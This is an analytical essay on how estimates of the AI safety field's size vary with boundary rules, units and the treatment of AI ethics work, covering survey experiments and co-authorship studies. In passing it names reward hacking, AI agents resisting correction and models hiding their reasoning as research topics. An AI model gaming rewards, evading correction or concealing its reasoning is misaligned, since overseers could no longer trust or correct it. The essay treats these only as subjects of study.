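# Counting fairness, AI ethics and responsible-AI work in estimates of the size of the AI safety field

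## What is being counted, and in what units

Funders, governments and researchers estimate the size of the AI safety field by counting the people who work to prevent harm from AI, the papers those people publish, or the money that pays for the work. The estimates vary widely. The careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, cites a 2025 estimate of about 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI, meaning risks that could end humanity or permanently take away its control over the future. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), estimated that firms supplying AI assurance employ 12,572 people in Britain alone. AI assurance covers services and tools for measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy or complies with the rules.

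Both numbers can be right. The 1,100 are full-time equivalents (FTEs) at organizations that openly describe their work as AI safety, where one FTE is one full-time worker or the same amount of part-time work. The 12,572 are employees of commercial suppliers. The department left out universities and non-profits, which employ many of the 1,100, so the larger figure does not include all of the smaller one.

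Estimates of the size of the AI safety field differ mostly in their boundary rule, the written test that decides whether a paper, person, organization or dollar is counted. A count centered on existential risk includes mainly work that aims to prevent catastrophe or loss of control from advanced AI. A broad count also includes work on ethics, fairness, privacy or explainability, or companies' in-house responsible-AI work.

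### Three bodies of work

In the smaller estimates, "AI safety" means research on keeping advanced AI from causing catastrophe or escaping human control. Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, traces this research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000. Roman Yampolskiy coined the name in 2010, according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016). In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave what had been a philosophical concern a technical agenda of five problems. These included reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers never intended, and robustness to distributional shift, which means behaving well on inputs unlike the training data. As late as 2021, the field had only workshops and panels at larger AI meetings and no conference of its own, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical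 Inquiry in AI Research* (2021). Many safety researchers post preprints or write for the web forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. AI companies and non-profits increasingly employ them, though members of the community also work in academia and policy organizations, according to *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*.

AI ethics is research and advocacy on harms AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace its roots to critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies. It gained momentum once AI systems in everyday use began to do visible, documented harm. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, date the formation of both AI ethics and AI safety to the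 mid-2010s. The main AI ethics conferences are FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). FAccT grew out of a workshop series that had run for over four years. Under its earlier name, FAT* (2018), it announced a meeting of more than 450 people in New York, with research from computer science, statistics, the social sciences and law. The typical employer in AI ethics is probably a university. Bo and colleagues interviewed five sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with its social setting, and six technical researchers. All five sociotechnical researchers worked or studied at a university, compared with four of the technical researchers. These samples are tiny, and sociotechnical researchers are not quite the same group as AI ethics researchers.

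Responsible AI is the usual corporate name for the policies, staff and tools an organization uses to try to make its AI fair, transparent, private, secure and lawful. It has no founding text. At the software company SAS, for example, a few colleagues began asking about risks to vulnerable populations, and the leadership then created a Data Ethics Practice, according to *The AI ethics trust engine*, a 2025 IBM Institute for Business Value report on a survey of 915 executives. The employer can be any large company that uses AI, and the work rarely sits in one department. Only 35% of the executives reported a dedicated team for organizing AI ethics activities, while more than half said that data, compliance, product, machine-learning and security teams each had significant influence over them. These staff mostly produce risk assessments, training, review decisions and audits, and very little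 of this work is presented at conferences.

Some people belong to more than one of these groups. Francesca Rossi leads responsible AI and AI governance at IBM, and in 2025 she also co-wrote a paper at AIES on corporate ethics investments. An analyst who added a count of ethics authors to a count of corporate staff would count her twice.

### Overlapping definitions

Loosely defined terms make the sorting harder. Häggström (2026), in *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, calls the two terms "fuzzy around the edges" and suggests a rough division in which AI ethics deals with the incremental effects of present-day AI, while AI safety puts more weight on the transformative consequences of future AI. People often use the terms without following that division.

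IBM defines AI ethics as a multidisciplinary field concerned with "how to optimize AI's beneficial impact while reducing risks and adverse outcomes". Its twelve examples of AI ethics issues include fairness, privacy, inclusion and accountability, but also robustness, value alignment and technology misuse. Robustness was on the 2016 safety agenda, and making AI act in accordance with human values is close to the center of AI safety research. Anyone who used IBM's definition to separate the two fields would classify a large part of AI safety as AI ethics.

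IBM's glossary lists five requirements for trustworthy AI: explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy. It defines responsible AI as "Trustworthy AI that is used in an environmentally and socially responsible way." Value alignment is on IBM's list for AI ethics but is not one of the five requirements, so whether an alignment researcher is counted can depend on whether the count uses IBM's definition of AI ethics or of trustworthy AI. IBM adds that other people use these words differently and that it is not prescribing its own definitions.

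The British government uses "safety" broadly enough to cover some ethics concerns. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gives "bias, privacy, and other socio-economic impacts like job loss" as examples of the risks AI poses, and calls dealing with them key to "the safe development and use of AI". A firm that audits hiring software for racial bias is therefore doing safety work in the department's sense. It would also qualify under what Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the Safety Conception in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), which counts a project as AI safety if it "aims to prevent or reduce the harms caused by AI systems". They note that this simple account is in tension with how safety researchers and organizations talk about their field. But the published research is broader than that talk might suggest. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mainly peer-reviewed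 work, found a wide range of concerns under the safety label, including existential risk.

Even single technical words can mislead. Explainability usually refers to methods for giving reasons for a model's outputs, often to users or to people affected by a decision, and most analysts would class it with ethics or responsible AI. Interpretability research studies how a model works internally, and usually counts as AI safety. But when Roytburg and Miller describe ethics research on transparency, they write of making automated decisions "interpretable to affected stakeholders". A keyword search for "interpretable" will return both kinds of paper, so someone has to read them to tell which is which.

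### The units

A paper count gives the same weight to a paper that two people wrote in a month and one that twenty people wrote in a year. It also depends on which venues the analyst searches. Roytburg and Miller took their papers from twelve conferences and excluded preprints, partly because preprints have not gone through peer review. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it omits safety research published only on a forum or a preprint server.

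An author is anyone named on at least one paper, which is a generous definition of who works in a field. Roytburg and Miller found 20,690 authors, but only 4,564 (22%) had written two or more of the papers in their collection. The rest may have careers in the subject, or may have helped with one project as students.

Using FTEs to account for part-time work requires judging how much of each person's week goes to safety. An employee count doesn't require that judgment, but it counts a full-time auditor the same as a lawyer who spends Fridays on AI policy.

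Money is also measured in several ways. Revenue is what customers pay a firm. Gross value added (GVA) is output minus the goods and services bought in to produce it, so it avoids double counting what firms buy from each other. Suppose a consultancy sells an AI audit for £100,000 and pays a specialist £40,000 for the testing, and neither firm buys anything else. Their combined revenue is £140,000, but their combined GVA is only £100,000, made up of £60,000 at the consultancy and £40,000 at the specialist. A grant is a sum that a funder awards at one date, often to cover several years and sometimes to pay for computing as well as salaries.

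These differences matter most when someone says that the broad field is so many times larger than the narrow one. Between papers and people, for example, the following always holds:

ratio of papers = ratio of people × ratio of papers per person

The ratio of papers equals the ratio of people only if people in the broad count publish as much, on average, as those in the narrow one. Compliance staff publish almost nothing, so adding Britain's 12,572 assurance employees to the 1,100 would multiply the number of people by about twelve but barely change the number of conference papers. Similarly, the ratio of spending equals the ratio of people only if pay and other costs per person are the same, on average, in both counts.

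Roytburg and Miller's data show the effect within one collection of papers. They scored each paper by its safety and ethics keywords, called it mixed if it matched both kinds, and then scored authors by their papers. The last column below is the total for the whole collection divided by the safety-only total.

| Unit | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed | Whole collection ÷ safety only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
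| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 | 2.2 |
| Authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 | 2.1 |
| Authors of two or more papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 | 3.7 |

There are slightly more ethics papers than safety papers, but about a third more safety authors than ethics authors. Among people who published at least twice, half have published in both areas. The combined field of repeat authors is 3.7 times the size of safety if these mixed authors are left out of safety, and 1.3 times if they are counted in it.

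The share attributed to specialized companies also depends on whether one counts firms or measures their output. These companies make up 84 of the 524 British assurance suppliers (16%) but produce £0.36 billion of the £1.01 billion in GVA (about 36%).

### What the totals are for

Funders and career advisers want to know how neglected a problem is because they expect an extra person or dollar to do more good where few people are already at work. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. In its article on AI's biggest problems, 80,000 Hours considers a wider set of risks, suspects that 1,100 is an undercount, and estimates "a few thousand" people. It compares them with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health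 Organization. The comparison suggests that AI risk is neglected, but it mixes units, because the employee totals include accountants and fundraisers, while the few thousand are people whose own work focuses on AI risk.

Journalists use small totals as criticism of AI companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", and compared investment in safety roles at AI companies with the money those companies spend on more powerful systems. Only staff inside the companies matter for that argument, not the size of the assurance industry.

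The British department wanted to know how large the assurance market was, how it compared with those of other countries and whether it could grow. For that purpose, it made sense to include any firm selling assurance, whatever the risk, and to exclude non-profits and universities because they do not provide commercial services. An estimate of neglectedness would need to include non-profits and universities.

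Vendors describe demand. In IBM's survey, organizations' AI ethics spending came to 7% of their AI spending in 2024, compared with a projected 4.3%. The organizations put AI at roughly 10% to 12% of their IT budgets, so AI ethics made up less than 1% of IT spending. Converting these percentages into a sum of money requires the size of the budgets. IBM's definition of AI ethics spending covers training, tools, personnel, outside consulting and research. IBM has little reason to prefer a narrower definition, because it sells AI consulting and software and advertises both in the report that contains the survey.

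Roytburg and Miller included both safety and ethics papers in their collection of 6,442 because they were studying how much the two communities collaborate. The collection is a sound basis for that question, but it doesn't measure staff or spending.

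## Deciding whether ethics and safety belong in one count

An analyst who has chosen a unit must still decide whether someone who studies discrimination by AI systems counts as part of the AI safety field. Researchers have given four main answers. Some would count only safety work, and some would list ethics separately because many ethicists reject the safety label. Others would count all work that prevents harm from AI together. A fourth group wants the two fields to cooperate without merging.

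Suppose a university researcher studies a model that ranks job applicants. She gives it pairs of résumés that differ only in the name, one more common among Black Americans and the other among white Americans, and measures the gap in scores. She does this full time and publishes at FAccT, so she would appear in almost any count of AI ethics. Whether she also belongs in a count of AI safety depends on which of these arguments one accepts.

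### Counting safety work alone

People who leave ethics out usually want to know how neglected catastrophic risk is. Their argument has three premises:

1. The count should show how much good one more person could do by working on catastrophic risk from AI.
2. One more person does less good where many people already work on the problem, because the earlier arrivals took the best opportunities.
3. Work on other harms, such as discrimination, takes few of those opportunities, because it does little to prevent a catastrophe.

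They conclude that the count should leave out work on other harms.

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the arithmetic behind the second premise. It splits the good that an extra person does into three factors:

good per extra person = (good ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra person)

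The three factors are the problem's scale, solvability and neglectedness. If N people already work on a problem, one more raises the total by a fraction of 1/N, so neglectedness is 1/N. Counting 10,000 people instead of 1,000 therefore makes the problem look a tenth as neglected.

*New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working* put the number working directly on existential risk from AI in 2022 at about 400 FTEs, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. The estimate used a narrow definition. It counted researchers, engineers and other staff who seemed to work directly on technical safety, strategy or governance, and only the time they spent on potentially existential risks. It excluded people still training for such work and engineers building AI systems that safety researchers might use but that had another main purpose. It also excluded ethics work on other risks, which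 it classed as "indirect".

Under this rule, the researcher who studies discrimination in hiring adds nothing to the total. Such discrimination is a serious harm, but it does not threaten humanity's survival, and she spends no time on any risk that does.

The third premise is the easiest to dispute. The 80,000 Hours post itself grants that much ethics work seems relevant to existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of present-day AI can magnify other existential risks. It proposes mechanisms but leaves estimates of their likelihood to later work, so it gives a reason to doubt the premise without showing that it is false. The link also seems more plausible for some harms than others. Misinformation could weaken a government's response to a crisis, but it is harder to see how a biased hiring model would.

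The more accurate count depends on the strength of that link. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1,000 people work directly on catastrophic risk, 9,000 work on AI ethics, and each ethics worker does a twentieth as much to reduce catastrophic risk as a direct worker. Together they do as much as 1,450 direct workers. Counting only the direct workers would then make the problem look 45% more neglected than it is, while counting everyone would make it look about a seventh as neglected as it is. If each ethics worker did roughly a quarter as much as a direct worker, the two counts would be off by about the same factor, and above that the broad count would be closer.

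80,000 Hours usually deals with this by scoring only direct effort and lowering the solvability score where indirect work has already taken the promising approaches. For example, few people work on preventing the causes of ageing, but 80,000 Hours thinks most of the progress has probably come from biomedical researchers working on related questions. A headcount of anti-ageing researchers would therefore be a poor guide to the total effort. It could still serve as the neglectedness figure if the solvability score took the other research into account, but quoting the headcount alone leaves out that correction.

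A commenter on the 2022 estimate raised a different objection, that many researchers outside the count do work that is "technically indistinguishable" from the work of people inside it. For example, the hiring researcher might look inside the model for the features that represent race and switch them off. A safety researcher might use the same method to find features that represent deception. Only the safety researcher would count under the 80,000 Hours rule, although each could use the other's results. The commenter also worried that researchers who have recently become concerned about catastrophe would take a narrow count to mean that they "don't count". That is a reason to present the number carefully, but it doesn't make the number wrong.

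Even an accurate count of a whole field may mislead a funder choosing a project. A crowded problem may still have a promising solution that hardly anyone is pursuing, as *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* points out in its title.

### Giving ethics its own line

The argument for counting ethics separately is that "AI safety" names a particular movement, with its own beliefs about which risks matter and what kind of AI people should build. Many AI ethicists reject those beliefs. On this view, counting them under AI safety misdescribes them and makes the movement look larger than it is.

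*Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, by the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru (2022), is the best-known attack on the label "AI safety". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Gebru wrote that the movement was driving the AI research agenda and creating a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. As an alternative, Gebru pointed to Te Hiku Media, which built language technology to revive te reo Māori and used a license meant to ensure that Māori data benefits Māori first.

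In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres (2024) extended the criticism to the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven overlapping belief systems: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the framework behind much of the drive for AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They also argue that the people building AGI use the language of safety "to evade accountability" for systems that harm marginalized groups. Someone who accepts this argument would find it perverse to count Gebru as an AI safety researcher.

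Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, describes the seven TESCREAL ideologies as a loosely connected group of beliefs and asks whether the label is informative. That matters for the history, but the case for counting ethics work on a separate line rests on ethicists rejecting the safety label, even if their reasons are bad.

Someone can reject a movement's name and still do the work the name describes. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems for defined tasks "for which we can develop safety protocols", which an engineer would recognize as a safety proposal. They object to the goal of AGI and the people pursuing it, but not to making AI systems safe.

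It is also unclear how many ethicists share their view. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) classed only about 1.5% of ethics papers as radically confronting the safety field, although researchers may have strong opinions about the dispute without mentioning it in print. Some critics want to widen the label rather than abandon it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson's 2023 article in *Science* as one of several proposals to broaden AI safety. Lazar and Nelson's position therefore fits a joint count better than a separate one.

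In practice, this position leads analysts to sort people by self-description. They ask people which field they work in, or infer it from the conferences they choose and the way they describe their research. The hiring researcher would probably count toward ethics, but a colleague at a safety institute who ran the same résumé test and called it a safety evaluation would count toward safety. Self-description is a reasonable way to measure the size of the two communities, but a poor way to measure how much work goes into a problem, because the same experiment can count toward either field.

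The answers would also depend on how the question is worded. *AI Safety for Everyone* warns that tying safety closely to existential risk may exclude people who are committed to AI safety but approach it from other angles. Such a person might say no when asked whether they belong to "the AI safety community" but yes when asked whether they work on making AI safe.

### Counting all work that prevents harm

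Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include the hiring researcher. They ask what concept of AI safety it would be best to have, a method philosophers call conceptual engineering. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A good concept of AI safety should explain why the field's central projects belong together, and it should help to reduce the harm AI does.
2. Defining the field by the prevention of harm does both jobs better than defining it by catastrophic risk or by the methods of safety engineering.
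3. Work on bias, privacy and economic harm aims to prevent harm from AI, just as work on catastrophic risk does.

They conclude that all of this work belongs to AI safety.

Much of the support for the second premise comes from how researchers work. Robustness, interpretability and training on human preferences are central topics in AI safety, and most technical research on them uses existing models and methods that have no special connection to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data. Some catastrophic risks are larger versions of familiar ones, such as damage to democratic processes severe enough to take away people's political power permanently. A definition based on engineering methods fails differently, because it leaves out philosophical work on whether AI agents would have reasons to seek power, which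 almost everyone regards as AI safety.

The claim about reducing harm is less convincing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. The first chooses projects purely by how much harm they are expected to prevent. The second considers only catastrophic harm, and the third only engineering methods. The first does best, but the way the communities are defined nearly guarantees that result, since only the first can choose any project on merit. A real funder with a broad remit might favor fashionable projects or harms that are easy to measure. If most funders did that, a specialist in catastrophic risk could prevent more harm than another generalist.

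They consider the worry that work on catastrophic risk would lose priority in a merged field. They answer that it would lose only its automatic claim to priority, and would keep that priority if it deserved it. They suspect it does not deserve more than other work. A reader who thinks human extinction is a serious possibility in the next few decades will disagree with that, whatever definition of safety they prefer.

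Another reason for caution is that Harding and Kirk-Giannini are proposing changes to the field. They want shared conferences, funders who will support work that isn't framed around catastrophe, and AI companies without separate ethics and safety teams. A count based on their definition measures how much work aims to prevent harm from AI, not the size of the community that now calls itself AI safety. A newspaper reader who saw the total under the heading "AI safety researchers" would probably misunderstand it.

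The definition also excludes some of AI ethics. Research on who may legitimately hold power over an AI system, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, or on new uses of AI that help people flourish is not mainly about harm. The hiring researcher qualifies if she measures bias in order to reduce it. A colleague's project on whether rejected applicants are owed an explanation, even one that would never improve the model, could fall outside the definition. A harm-based total is therefore not the sum of the ethics and safety fields.

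People who favor a joint count can also cite Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone*, which calls for a more inclusive idea of safety, though the review used a much narrower one to select papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched titles, abstracts and keywords for AI terms together with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers in databases and 117 more by following references from 11 influential works, and kept 383 after screening. Of the eight types of risk in those papers, the most common was noise and outliers in data, such as wrongly labeled training examples. The least common was undesirable behavior, which includes questions such as whether an AI agent would accept correction.

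The review's search might have missed a paper on racial bias in hiring, because the abstract would probably discuss fairness and disparity. The paper could have matched by accident if it called its results "robust". The reviewers also excluded papers that were specific to one application and offered no broader lesson for AI safety, so they might have removed a study of a single hiring model. The breadth the review found is therefore mostly in ordinary engineering reliability, and we cannot use the review to estimate how much ethics research a joint count should add.

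### Cooperating without merging

Several writers think ethics and safety researchers should cooperate where their interests meet but remain in separate fields. They argue that the fields share practical problems and opponents, but that each has its own questions and ways of working, which a merger could damage.

Häggström argues that the apparent conflict between the fields rests mostly on misunderstandings, and that ethicists and safety researchers would do better to join forces politically against AI accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested that such an alliance could work through an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. For example, an ethicist might want compulsory audits of AI systems to catch discrimination, and a safety researcher might want them to catch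 dangerous capabilities. In 2023, Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher urged both sides to judge particular risks separately from the politics surrounding them.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh divide "bridging" into connecting the communities, reconciling their worldviews and identifying shared problems, and they defend only the last. The communities have different priorities and sources of funding, so connecting them may not be feasible, and a forced synthesis could weaken research that benefits from being independent. One shared problem is finding out what people value and getting AI systems to respect it.

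The disagreement with Harding and Kirk-Giannini is clearest over how to organize an institution. They want AI companies to stop having separate ethics and safety teams. In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recommend institutions that cover both sets of concerns but suggest assigning them to different teams or departments. Separate teams keep either subject from crowding out the other, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that problems lying between the two may go unattended and that each team may reinvent the other's methods.

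Cooperation alone gives an analyst no boundary rule, since two fields can work closely together whether one counts them jointly or not. But it does suggest a sensible format, with a figure for each field and another for the overlap. For a headcount:

combined total = safety + ethics − people in both

The hiring researcher at first works only in ethics. If she then spends one day a week helping a safety team test whether a model hides its reasoning, a headcount includes her in both fields and subtracts her once from the combined total. A full-time-equivalent (FTE) count needs no subtraction because it records her as 0.8 in ethics and 0.2 in safety.

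### The distraction argument

Bristow and colleagues also advise people to test contested claims empirically where they can. One of the most contested claims is that attention to existential risk distracts from harms AI is doing now. Molly White, in *Effective obfuscation*, wrote that once people believe AI might soon destroy or save the world, it is easy to distract them from problems such as algorithmic bias. A *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

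*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) addresses the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms because it has effects such as more hype and investment in AI. The paper questions whether the talk causes these effects, since the release of ChatGPT may explain both the investment and the fear. It also questions whether the effects would be a distraction, since extra investment would not necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms. It does accept that technology executives who oppose regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from those harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. They can, but that does not settle what happens when work on both draws on the same budget.

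Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on members of the public. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

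Depending on the experiment, participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing a harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, or how large its impact would be if it happened. As expected, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument is right, they should also have lowered the ratings for immediate harms. The table shows their effects on those ratings. The adjusted P values account for the number of hypotheses tested, and a value below 0.05 is usually considered statistically significant.

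| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
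| Impact if they happened | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven effects is negative. It is the largest of those on the ten-point scale, and it just misses the threshold. It would be some evidence of distraction on its own, but the third study, which used the same question with a larger sample, found no such fall. The one clearly significant effect is that existential headlines increased concern about immediate harms. That result comes from the capability question, which Hoes and Gilardi later suspected of conflating likelihood and impact. The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people much less worried about present harms. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

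The results are much weaker evidence about budgets and staff. A participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a foundation that spends money on one has less left for the other. The participants were also ordinary users of Prolific, an online recruitment platform, who do not decide whom companies hire or what foundations fund. A few hundred executives, officials and grantmakers have far more influence over those decisions, and they have heard arguments about AI risk for years, often from people seeking their support. Public opinion may eventually affect public spending through elections, but an experiment with five headlines cannot show by how much.

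In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes drew the modest conclusion that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals, which leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

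Spending figures would be more relevant, but they are easy to misread. Suppose ethics receives $60 million of a $100 million total, and five years later it receives $80 million of $200 million. Its share has fallen from 60% to 40%, although it has gained $20 million. Given only these figures, concern about existential risk may have brought new money into the field, or it may have diverted money that would otherwise have taken ethics to $120 million. Finding out which happened would require estimating what the same funders would have done otherwise, perhaps by comparing funders who became interested in existential risk with similar ones who did not. If a government institute dropped bias from its remit and took up catastrophic risk with the same staff, that would be fairly direct evidence that existential risk had drawn resources away from ethics.

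Analysts therefore have a practical reason to list the two fields separately, even if they favor a joint total. If a company with 20 people working on ethics and 20 on safety moves ten from ethics to safety, a joint count shows 40 people before and after. It can't be used to check whether one field is drawing people away from the other, however many move.

### Matching the boundary rule to the purpose

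Each of the four positions suits a different question, so none gives the right rule for every count. The table matches each of four common purposes with a rule and shows how that rule would treat the hiring researcher in an FTE count.

| Purpose | Boundary rule | The hiring researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Judging how neglected catastrophic risk is | Time spent on work meant to prevent catastrophe or loss of control, at any kind of organization | 0 |
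| Measuring the total effort to make AI less harmful | Any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI | 1 |
| Finding out whether one field grows at the other's expense | Separate lines for ethics and safety, with mixed work shown and the same rules every year | 1 for ethics, 0 for safety |
| Describing the research communities | The field people say they belong to | Whichever she names |

The first rule is the most useful for a funder or someone choosing a career, but the estimate should include a test of its main assumption. An analyst can recalculate the total with ethics work weighted at, say, 5% and 25% of direct work. If the problem still looks neglected at 25%, the dispute over indirect work makes little difference to the decision. The rule should also cover people outside organizations that call themselves AI safety groups, because otherwise the estimate depends as much on how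 organizations label themselves as on how much work is done.

The second rule is more useful to a government planning policy on every kind of AI risk. It depends on what a project aims to do, so the analyst has to look at individual projects. Counting everyone who attends an ethics conference would include people who study legitimacy or justice, and would miss engineers who reduce bias in products but never publish.

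When an estimate's readers are unknown, it is best to publish separate counts of safety, ethics and mixed work, along with the rule for what belongs in each. Readers can then add up the counts they need, which they cannot do with a single total.

Whichever counting rule an analyst chooses, the description of the problem has to match it. 80,000 Hours warns that people can make a problem look more or less pressing by changing how they define it, and that using one definition for its scale and another for its neglectedness will throw off the results. Someone who lists discrimination, lost privacy and human extinction as the harms at stake, and then says that only about a thousand people are working on them, makes this mistake, because that count leaves out the hiring researcher, who works on one of those harms.

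## Testing whether the two groups work as one field

A single total for AI safety and AI ethics can be useful as a measure of the amount of work, even if the two groups never interact. Treating it as the size of one community assumes that safety and ethics researchers work together, or at least discuss each other's ideas. Roytburg and Miller tested the first assumption by studying who publishes with whom. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tested the second by scoring how much papers in each field discuss the other.

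### Sorting the papers

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They compiled 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "facial recognition", and kept every paper that matched at least one. On a test set of 225 papers, the keywords found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but they also matched many unrelated ones. The real rates are probably lower, because the safety and ethics papers in the test set came from the same surveys as the keywords.

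To remove the unrelated papers, they gave the remaining 11,831 titles and abstracts to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and told it to keep only papers whose main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and one agreed with 91% of them and the other with 94%.

The safety, ethics and mixed labels come from a score for each paper:

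safety-to-ethics score = safety keyword matches ÷ (safety keyword matches + ethics keyword matches)

A paper is "pure" safety only if it scores exactly 1 and pure ethics only if it scores exactly 0, so a paper that matches three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75 and is mixed. The same rule applies to authors, so a researcher with nine safety papers and one ethics paper is mixed, as is a researcher with five of each.

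These labels are rough because they rely on keywords. The safety list includes "explainability" and "testing", while the ethics list includes "transparency" and "hate speech". A paper on jailbreaks that gives hate speech as an example of harmful output could count as mixed even if its authors have no interest in ethics research.

### Who writes with whom

The study's main measure is homophily, the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. Here, two authors are linked if they have written a paper together.

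Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe work on safety, and each has written with the other two. Dev, Ema and Femi work on ethics, and Ema has written with both Dev and Femi. Chloe has also written with Dev. Five of the six co-authorship links are inside a group, so homophily is 83%. Safety researchers have four links, three of them with each other (75%). Ethics researchers have three links, two of them with each other (67%).

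The real network, which leaves out anyone with only one paper, looks much like this one. Overall homophily is 83.1%, with 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. If authors had the same number of links but chose collaborators regardless of field, only about 51% of links would stay inside a group. Safety and ethics researchers therefore tend to collaborate within their own group, though about one collaboration in six is between the two groups.

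Another researcher, Gus, has published in both fields and has written papers with Ana and Dev. Leaving him out keeps homophily at 83%. Counting him as a safety researcher lowers it to 75%, because his link with Ana is within the safety group but his link with Dev crosses into the other group. Putting him in a third, mixed group lowers it to 63%, because both his links then cross between groups.

Mixed authors, who have published on both safety and ethics, make up 51% of the network (2,328 of 4,564 authors). The three published percentages fit together exactly if every link joins two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each. That suggests the calculation either dropped the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. If it dropped them, the 83.1% figure leaves out just over half of the authors, including those most likely to work across the divide. If it assigned them to a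 side, many of the links "inside safety" involve people who have also published on ethics. Either way, Roytburg and Miller overstate the result when they write that over four in five collaborations are between authors who focus exclusively on one field.

Many authors have some contact with both fields, but we can't tell from the 51% labelled mixed how many work in both. If authors with two papers had picked them at random from the collection, 59% of those authors would be mixed. If each had stuck to one field and become mixed only through an occasional mixed paper, about 18% would be. The 51% is closer to the first figure, but it includes prolific authors, who have more chances to be labelled mixed because of a stray keyword. An author who stuck to one field would still have a 63% chance of being mixed after ten papers.

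Roytburg and Miller's second network, which links papers that share an author, is better evidence of overlap. Homophily falls to 71.2% in this network and is only 46.5% for safety papers, so more than half of safety papers' links lead to papers outside safety. They attribute this to a small number of "bridge" authors.

### How far apart the authors are

Roytburg and Miller also measured the number of steps between authors, where each step links two co-authors. They found that 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps of each other. When they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels but kept the co-author links, the figure was 21.5%. They present the gap as confirmation of a schism, but the full breakdown in their preprint is less clear-cut.

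| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
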